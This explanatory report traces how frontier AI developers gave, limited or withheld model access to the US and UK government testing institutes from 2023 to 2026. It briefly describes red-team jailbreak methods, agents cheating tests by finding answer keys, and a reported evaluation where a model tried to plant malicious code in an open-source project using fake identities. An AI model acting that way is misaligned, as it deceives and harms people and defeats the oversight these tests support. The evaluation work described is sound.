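# What frontier AI developers asked of government AI testing institutes

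## The US and UK testing institutes and what they do

The US and UK governments each run a public body that tests the most capable AI models for serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both bodies date from 2023. The US body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the UK body is the AI Security Institute. Their work depends on the companies that train the models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These companies have so far been free to decide whether government testers see a new model before its release. They have offered access, and have also asked for funding and a legal basis for the institutes, limits on what the institutes test and, in 2026, rules on compulsory testing.

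### Frontier models and how to test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. "General-purpose" means that the same model writes software, answers chemistry questions and plans holidays, so its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. A frontier model of two years ago is an ordinary one today. Some governments have defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. In June 2026, the US government instead asked the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury to develop a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The NSA will apply it to new models and decide which ones count as frontier models. A developer in the scheme may ask in advance whether a model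 still in training is likely to qualify, but nobody outside can check the answer.

Testers examine a model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. A capability test measures whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or produce a pathogen, or help a person do it. Some tests are sets of exam questions. In practical tests, the tester gives the model software tools and a simulated network, then records how far it gets.

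Another kind of test measures "uplift", the difference a model makes to what people can achieve. The tester gives the same task to two comparable groups, one with the model and one with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compares the results. A model can answer expert questions well and still provide little uplift, because the information is easy to find anyway or because the hard part is hands-on laboratory skill. The method is still unsettled. In November 2026, CAISSI published draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

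Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to keep users from reaching a dangerous capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Testers act as attackers, typically disguising a forbidden request as fiction or splitting it into parts that look harmless. The useful result is how much skill and time the attack took.

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. A model may refuse to do something it is able to do, so capability tests work best on an unreleased version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Safeguard tests need the version that customers will get. The results have to be read together, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none.

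Neither kind of test can prove a model safe. A tester with better tools or more attempts may find an ability that the first tester missed, and a new attack may get past a filter that blocked earlier ones. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, can score well by finding the answer key, and CAISI has published a research post on this kind of cheating.

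### Why the timing matters

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. This requires the developer's cooperation, because nobody else has the model. After release, a tester usually needs no one's permission, because it can buy access like any customer or, if the model is open-weight, download the trained parameters and run them on its own machines. The US institute could assess GLM-5.2 without the cooperation of its Chinese developer, Z.ai, because Z.ai had released it as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026.

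An early test gives the developer more options, such as strengthening a filter, postponing the launch or keeping the model in-house. After launch, the developer can still patch or withdraw a closed model, which customers reach only through the company's servers, but some users may already have done harm with it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

Tests before release also have weaknesses. They tend to be short, the tested version may differ from the released one, and testers cannot foresee everything users will build around a model. That is a good reason to test both before and after release. The agreements that the US institute announced in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover both kinds of assessment, as well as joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*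 (2026).

A warning about a closed model also stays useful for only a limited time. In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a hacking skill that testers find in an unreleased closed model will be available in a model anyone can download, without the original developer's safeguards, within about half a year of the closed model's launch.

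### The UK institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding ("foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model). The investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, and it was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce a lasting organisation called the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute because they wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech.

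The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry and its staff are civil servants. It conducts research, tests ways to reduce risks and works with developers and other governments. The department describes it as a research organisation in the footer of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed. Jade Leung's roles also connect the institute to the centre of government. In September 2026 she became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a newer body than the taskforce of 2023 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

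### The US institute and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, a federal laboratory that mainly works on measurement and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, and industry generally follows its standards by choice.

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order after returning to office in 2025, but the institute survived. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same": evaluating models, dealing with industry and helping to write voluntary standards.

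The center's second change of name followed an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which instructed federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that the instruction covers official correspondence, websites and reports. NIST last edited its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name CAISSI on October 12 in reporting a plan to move three of the center's officials. The new name therefore most likely took effect in the two weeks after the order.

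Agencies have not used the new terminology consistently. NIST's page for the renamed center still links to a "CAISI Assessment", and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. The new term can also mislead, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while in the center's name it covers the same commercial models as before.

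The center's official duties changed little with its second renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats almost word for word the list that the Commerce Department issued for CAISI in June 2025, but replaces "AI" with "SI" and mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with general references to NIST staff. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden back doors, and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

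The US institute must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In March, NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI at home and abroad as the institute's first two focus areas. The US institute is therefore both a tester and an advocate for the industry. The mission on the UK institute's home page does not include promoting British companies.

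### What neither institute can do

Neither institute has a general power to demand a model from a company or to stop a release. The American institute's list of duties provides for voluntary agreements and includes no power to inspect, approve or refuse. The institute also had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Commerce Secretary can rename the institute by announcement, and a later one can reorganise or close it unless Congress intervenes.

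The orders and agreements of 2026 have not filled the gap. A president can direct federal agencies, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose new duties on private companies. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", is dated June 2. The tasks and deadlines listed in Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* fall on federal bodies. The order only invites developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

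In September Trump and the heads of large technology companies signed a Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. TechSpot found no mention of penalties for breaking these promises, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The White House has since launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the industry may be allowed to set up a self-regulatory organisation under that plan. Such an organisation could write rules for its members, but that would not give CAISSI legal authority over them.

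The UK institute is in a similar position. When it launched in 2023, the government said it was not a regulator and that its evaluations would not certify any system as safe. As a directorate, it cannot compel companies to do anything unless legislation gives it that power. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, October 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

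Laws made for other purposes, such as export controls, may let a government act against a particular model or transaction, but they do not require every frontier model to undergo a government test. The institutes do have expertise and an audience. They can tell a developer about a flaw in time to fix it, warn other parts of government, or publish their findings.

### Money and leadership

The US has most of the leading AI developers but a much smaller testing institute than the UK. Garance Burke reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, November 8, 2026) that CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. That implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million.

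| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget, as reported in November 2026 | $10 million | Roughly $80 million, implied by the ratio in ABC News |
| Leadership, November 2026 | An acting director, who also heads NIST | Two directors |
| Staff, November 2026 | "Tiny", with recent departures; no headcount given | No headcount given |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 24, 2026) includes an additional £120 million for the UK institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The Treasury gave this figure as a total, so it is not comparable to an annual budget.

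Besides its money problems, CAISI has had high turnover in its leadership. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed. It has since issued guidance on how to run tests, including the November draft on uplift, but the public cannot learn from this how a particular model performed. The turnover also makes it harder for developers to know who will handle their confidential models and whether new leaders will keep to understandings reached with their predecessors.

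### Five questions for a developer

A company that says it supports government testing may be offering testers a few days with a finished product, or accepting that an official could cancel its launch. Such positions differ on five questions.

1. Who gets access, and to what? A company may open its models to one institute or to both. It may supply only the public version or also one without safeguards, and it may do so weeks before release or on the day.
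2. What does the institute test? The range can stop at weapons and cyberattacks. It can also take in loss of control, where a developer can no longer direct, modify or shut down its own model. Foreign models may be part of the work too.
3. Who pays, and under what law? An institute that lives on a minister's decision can lose its staff or its purpose quickly. A statute and a regular budget would make it harder to abolish, and could also fix the limits of its job.
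4. Is testing compulsory? Under a voluntary agreement a company can withdraw when a test becomes inconvenient, and a competitor can decline from the start. A legal duty would bind both, but somebody would have to define which models it covers.
5. What follows from a bad result? The institute might only advise, leaving the decision with the developer. It might publish its findings. Or the law might let an official delay, forbid or reverse the release, in which case the quality of the test and the right to appeal against it matter far more.

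## The 2023 promise of early access for the UK, and what was delivered

On June 12, 2023, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Britain's tester was still the taskforce, and the country would not have a permanent institute for several more months.

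Early access lets testers work on a model before the public can use it, whereas priority access may mean only a place at the front of the queue for a product already on sale. Because Sunak joined the two words with "or", a company could keep the promise by giving only priority access. He did not say how many models the companies would share, how long before launch they would share them, or whether testers would get the safeguard-free versions needed for capability tests.

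The stated purpose was also modest. Access would help the government build better evaluations and understand the technology's opportunities and risks, and a team can do much of that with an older model. Sunak did not say that anyone would test each new model before launch, or that a bad result would delay a launch. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share.

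### The wording at Bletchley Park

More companies joined at the Bletchley Park summit on November 2, 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the countries and companies "agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of AI models" against critical national security, safety and societal risks. The government added in its press release that governments had a role in making sure outside safety testing took place, and presented this as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone.

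Sunak's spoken version was stronger. He said governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", as quoted in the *AI Safety Newsletter* of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. According to a news article, the companies had also agreed to "deepen" the access the taskforce already had.

Sunak's sentence sets the release date as a deadline, but the official summary sets none. A company can "collaborate on testing" by commenting on a draft test or by giving access to a model after launch. "Next generation" is also vague, because each developer decides whether a new model is a new generation or an update. Neither version specifies how deep the access would be or who would choose the models. In practice the companies would decide, because they held the models and had signed no public contract.

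### What the companies had delivered by spring 2024

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had "begun pre-deployment testing for potentially harmful capabilities on advanced AI systems". That line does not include the name of any company or model. The institute was then about eight months old, including its time as a taskforce, and had just taken on 23 technical researchers.

But Politico soon reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so, according to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful publicly available language model, without first giving the institute a chance to test it.

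Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He was probably right that it was difficult, because developers change a model until shortly before launch, and a new public body had to learn to test it in the days that remained. Sources at other companies worried that trade secrets might leak and that tests might delay releases. These are reasons for failing to carry out an agreement, but they were just as foreseeable at Bletchley.

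Meta's spokesperson objected on principle, arguing that Meta was an American company and should have to comply only with American regulations. But Britain was asking for voluntary cooperation and had no regulation for Meta to comply with. By the British account, Meta's representatives had agreed at the summit to cooperate. Meta's objection also reflected an understandable worry that a launch could wait on a dozen tests if every country with an institute wanted its own. The British and American institutes, however, had just signed an agreement, on April 1, 2024, to test models jointly and share access to them, which offered a way to avoid duplicate tests. Because Meta was publishing the weights of its main models, a test after release would have come too late.

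The newsletter carries no reply from OpenAI.

It is unclear how far to trust Politico's account. Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had ever made a firm commitment. One suspected that a vague summit session had become a promise through retelling. Another thought there had probably been a verbal or handshake agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but no written term. The best evidence for that view is that neither Clark nor Meta's spokesperson denied having promised anything, but this is not very strong evidence because a company has good reasons not to contradict a prime minister in public. The reporters may also have missed some access, since developers may not want to reveal that an unreleased model exists by confirming a test of it.

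The institute (AISI) published its first results in May 2024. AISI's *Fourth progress report* explains that they concerned models that were already publicly available, so they did not settle whether the UK had received the early access promised in 2023.

### What Seoul added

That same month Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit, in Seoul, where Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments and to disclose whether outside bodies had taken part in the testing.

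These were written promises with named signatories, an improvement on Bletchley, but they offered the UK institute less than Sunak had announced six months before. A developer could keep a promise of disclosure by reporting that no government had tested its model. Signatories also agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, by independent testers, their home governments or others. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, the home government is that of the United States.

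### The models the institute is known to have tested

Access had improved by late 2024. AISI published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, both conducted jointly with the US institute before deployment. Its later publications cover several more models, but their headlines often omit whether the test came before the launch. For the summer of 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds Anthropic's Mythos 5 to the models tested, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) adds OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

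| Developer | Model | Date of report or test | Was the test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Report of November 19, 2024 | Yes, with the US institute |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Report of November 26, 2025 | Yes, on a pre-release snapshot |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Report of spring 2026 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Summer 2026 | Unclear; only selected US organisations were customers |
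| Google DeepMind | No model named | By spring 2024 | Yes, according to Politico |
| OpenAI | o1 | Report of December 18, 2024 | Yes, with the US institute |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Report of spring 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Unclear; the test fell in the week of release |

AISI has dated its testing to before release for only three named models. The true number is probably higher, because the institute does not have to publish confidential tests. Google DeepMind was the only company that Politico credited with keeping its promise in 2024, yet no Gemini model appears in the headlines of the institute's blog through October 2026. Models from Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Inflection, which are all on the Bletchley list, are also absent from the headlines.

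AISI lists "priority access to top models" among its advantages on its introductory page for recruits and visitors. Priority access is the weaker of the two terms in Sunak's phrase.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind lost its reputation as the reliable partner in 2025. That March, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without accompanying details of its safety testing. In an August 29 open letter published by the activist group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories, including former Defence Secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords known for her work on digital rights, called the release "a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment.

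Google did not answer an earlier press question about whether it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with governments. A spokesperson later told Time that the company had shared the model with the UK institute. But the institute did not have it before deployment, according to a summary of Time's article, *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*.

The lawmakers' complaint under the Seoul commitments was mainly about publication. They had a good case on that point, because people had been using the model for some time before they could read how Google had assessed it. The late access was a separate failing. Google could defend it under the June 2023 wording, since access soon after launch may well count as "priority" access, but not under Sunak's wording at Bletchley, "before they are released". Google accurately said that it had shared the model, but it didn't say when, which was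 what mattered to a tester.

### Agreements without a law

While this dispute continued, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July. Such memoranda state shared intentions and normally create no legal duty. In September 2025, AISI described its work with the two companies as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December. In May 2026, it added a collaboration with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and research how society can withstand misuse.

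According to Anthropic's account of September 2025, which Ticong summarises, government researchers received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never sees, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers, which filter out forbidden questions and answers, while looking for ways around them. Anthropic says it changed its defences in response. This was much more access than Sunak announced in 2023. By then, the companies with the weakest record of giving access in spring 2024 were giving the institute enough for worthwhile tests.

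They were free to stop, however. Successive governments have talked about changing that, and in 2024 ministers said they planned "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier AI. But Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, that in September 2025 no rules yet obliged developers to share their models. In Hersey's view, OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships with testing bodies" as part of a wider effort to avoid strict rules in both countries.

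That is an outsider's view of the companies' motives, and there are few statements on the subject from the companies themselves. In the replies that reporters obtained during the disputes of 2024 and 2025, Anthropic cited practical difficulties, Meta rejected British requirements, and Google DeepMind said it had shared its model. None of the three asked Parliament to turn the promise into law, but only Meta's answer amounts to opposition. Those exchanges do not include OpenAI's position on a British duty.

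### September 2026: the US goes first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without giving it to the UK institute first, as the Financial Times reported. The model shares its underlying system with Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, but Fable blocks sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Mythos lets vetted researchers do. The institute could still examine Fable like any other customer, but it did not have the version with relaxed safeguards.

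This was the first known gap since access had become routine, and British officials had more to lose by then. Reports in several outlets, including *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), called it the first time that Anthropic had bypassed the institute, but if Politico was right about Claude 3, Anthropic had done so before.

Anthropic gave a partial explanation in its launch announcement, which Jones quotes. The model was "only available to a set of US organisations", and the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Others in Britain feared that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts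 UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

A rule limiting a model to American organisations does not fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way after a US government review and the institute had still tested it. Ticong asks what was different this time but does not answer.

One possible reason the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 is what happened when it tested Mythos 5. During cyber evaluations, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade its maintainer. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. That pause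 might have kept the institute from getting Mythos 5.1 even without pressure from the US government. This is conjecture, and Anthropic's announcement mentions only the US government.

The pressure from Washington became public on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects these models with the request.

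A senior US official told Politico that the White House made the request to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official also pointed out that the companies are American and described the request as standing policy for "every new frontier model".

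The security argument would justify a short delay in British access. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, and a government may reasonably want to patch its own networks before more people use the model. But the companies set their launch dates with customers and rivals in mind, and if the American review lasts until the launch, asking Britain to go second has the same effect as excluding it from pre-release testing.

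The claim that this had been the policy with "every" new model is harder to reconcile with the record, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 that summer and GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release. The American reviewers may have finished first both times, or the official may have been describing a recent practice as an old one. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

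Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, whose reporters wrote that the company appeared to have agreed so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company publicly defended the British arrangement or endorsed the American request. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The White House reversed its decision within three weeks, as The Telegraph reported on October 11. American developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

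Butcher describes the original request as an order and says that it prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but the request became public more than three weeks after the model's launch, and it is unclear when the White House first made it. Anthropic may have seen little difference between an order and a request. The administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, so the company knew what might happen if it refused.

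### Whether anyone broke the promise

The June 2023 pledge was so loose that a company could break it only by refusing the government any access. If Politico's account is correct, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to meet Sunak's version of the Bletchley agreement by spring 2024. Google DeepMind failed to meet it with Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later. But the companies never published terms of their own that they could be held to.

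By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had done much more than they originally pledged, so it is unfair to treat the whole affair as a broken promise. In the case of Mythos 5.1, the most likely explanation is that another government overrode the pledge. The vagueness of the 2023 pledge made that easier, because Anthropic could point only to its habit of cooperation and had no dated, written obligation to the UK institute to show the White House.

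A British law would have given the companies a firmer reason to refuse, but it would also have exposed them to conflicting demands from two governments, and the American government can restrict their exports. Britain was not about to pass such a law. The amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan planned to announce on October 12 would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not require developers to show anyone an unreleased model.

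## Why OpenAI and Anthropic offered the US government early access in 2024

The US government at first asked for less than Sunak had. On July 21, 2023, less than six weeks after his London speech, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. According to the full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the tests would check whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it could copy itself, among other dangers.

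The companies said they would draw on "independent domain experts" for this work and work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. They did not promise to let a government agency test a model. One likely reason is that the US had no agency to do this. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the host Gregory Allen recalled wondering at the time who in the government was qualified to test the companies' models.

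President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, which led to the US institute, added a legal duty, but only a duty to report (Federal Register, 2023). Using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, it told the Commerce Secretary to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs, how they protected model weights and how their models had performed in red-team tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

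Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, told Allen in July 2024 that most models on the market had been trained with at most about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold. Another part of the Commerce Department was still writing the detailed rules. The government would therefore see companies' own test results for a class of model that hardly existed yet, but it needed the companies' consent to run its own tests.

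### Altman's offer and the August agreements

OpenAI's safety record drew criticism in the summer of 2024. On July 12 the Washington Post reported that the company's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o, a report Senator Chuck Grassley cited in a letter to OpenAI about its secrecy agreements. Ten days after the Post's report, five other senators sent the company a letter with twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). In the ninth, they asked whether OpenAI would commit to making its next foundation model available to US agencies for testing before release. In a footnote they cited Politico's report on the tests that Britain had been unable to carry out.

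Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), he repeated a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research and said it would not enforce most of its non-disparagement agreements, which had stopped former employees from criticising it. Within a day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on social media that his team had been working on an agreement to give the US institute early access to OpenAI's next foundation model, in order to "push forward the science of AI evaluations" (quoted in PetaPixel, *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI*, 2024).

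On August 29, four weeks later, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, each company had signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

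NIST's announcement did not include the text of either memorandum. It did not define a "major" model, or say how many days testers would have or whether they would get a version without safeguards. It also did not say whether the institute could publish its findings or what would happen after a bad result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

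Each company gave its reasons in a sentence or two. Anthropic's Jack Clark said that the collaboration "leverages their wide expertise to rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Kwon cited the institute's role in "defining U.S. leadership" and hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on". *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*, a Reuters report (Varghese, 2024), includes both statements. Neither man mentioned weapons or cyberattacks, but a month earlier Kelly had told Allen that the institute could draw on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber expertise and on the health, energy and homeland security departments for biological risks.

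### The companies that did not sign

In the same interview Kelly said the institute had commitments from "all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on testing before release. She traced them to the White House commitments and to a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. That was a generous reading of the White House commitments, which don't mention testing by a government body. A month later the institute announced two signed agreements, but it had none with Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI.

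Neither NIST's announcement nor Varghese's report includes an explanation from any of these five companies. They may have refused or still been negotiating, or the institute may not have asked them yet.

NIST (2024) had listed Meta and Microsoft in February as members of a consortium that advised the institute, so they were not avoiding it. Kelly said the consortium had 280 member organisations and task forces on subjects such as biosecurity, but this work did not involve handing over unreleased models. Google had let the UK institute test its models, so it presumably did not object to government testing in general. Meta had rejected British requirements because it was an American company, but that reason did not apply to an American tester. Neowin's *The U.S. AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models* suggested that access to Meta's models was not a problem because Meta publishes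 them, but publishing gives access only after release.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, the institute had renegotiated the first two agreements.

The companies' internal reasoning in 2024 is not public, so any account of their motives has to rest on what they said, when they acted and how they differed from competitors in a similar position. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

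### Knowledge that only governments hold

A company can hire virologists and hackers to test its model, but it cannot check the model's answers about nuclear weapons against classified information. Biden's order had told the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. Officials with access to the classified information can run the tests and tell the developer which kinds of answer to block, without explaining exactly why.

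Both companies also pointed to federal expertise on other occasions and kept cooperating after the political pressure eased, as we would expect if they signed for this reason. In a letter of August 21, 2024 about a California bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies, including the institute, could best manage the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because of their "in-depth policy and technical expertise". On the same day, Anthropic (2024) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that its work with biodefence and cyber experts pointed to serious misuse in perhaps one to three years, and referred to "federal expertise in national security matters". The agreements in force in 2026 support testing in classified environments, which would be unnecessary if the government had nothing secret to contribute.

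But when Altman made his offer, the institute had not yet begun testing frontier models before release. Kelly said this would start in the coming months. Most of the "wide expertise" that Clark praised was in other agencies, and the institute's job was to bring it together. Google, Meta and Microsoft also had no access to the government's secrets and would have benefited from the same help. So this explanation shows why an agreement was worth having, but not why only two companies had one by the end of August 2024.

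### Public trust

Altman posted OpenAI's offer publicly within ten days of the senators' letter and four weeks before there was a signed agreement to announce. This timing is consistent with an attempt to repair the company's reputation, since a company with that aim has reason to respond to criticism quickly and publicly, without waiting for the final terms. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* described the offer as a possible "strategic move by OpenAI to regain trust".

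OpenAI also had more reason than Anthropic to show that it would cooperate with government testers. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their UK pledge by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had given the British testers any model before launch.

Still, Altman wrote that his team "has been working" with the institute, so the talks may well have begun before the senators sent their letter. The letter may have affected only when he made the talks public.

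The evidence is thinner for Anthropic. The senators had not written to Anthropic, and its public statement came with NIST's announcement, not in answer to a scandal. It did have a more general interest in being believed. Anthropic complained in its letter to Newsom that "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about their safety tests. An honest developer gains from an outside check if its competitors can exaggerate freely. But the check builds public trust only if the public learns the result, and NIST had not said whether the public would. The two institutes did publish reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before the end of the year.

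### Federal testing instead of state law

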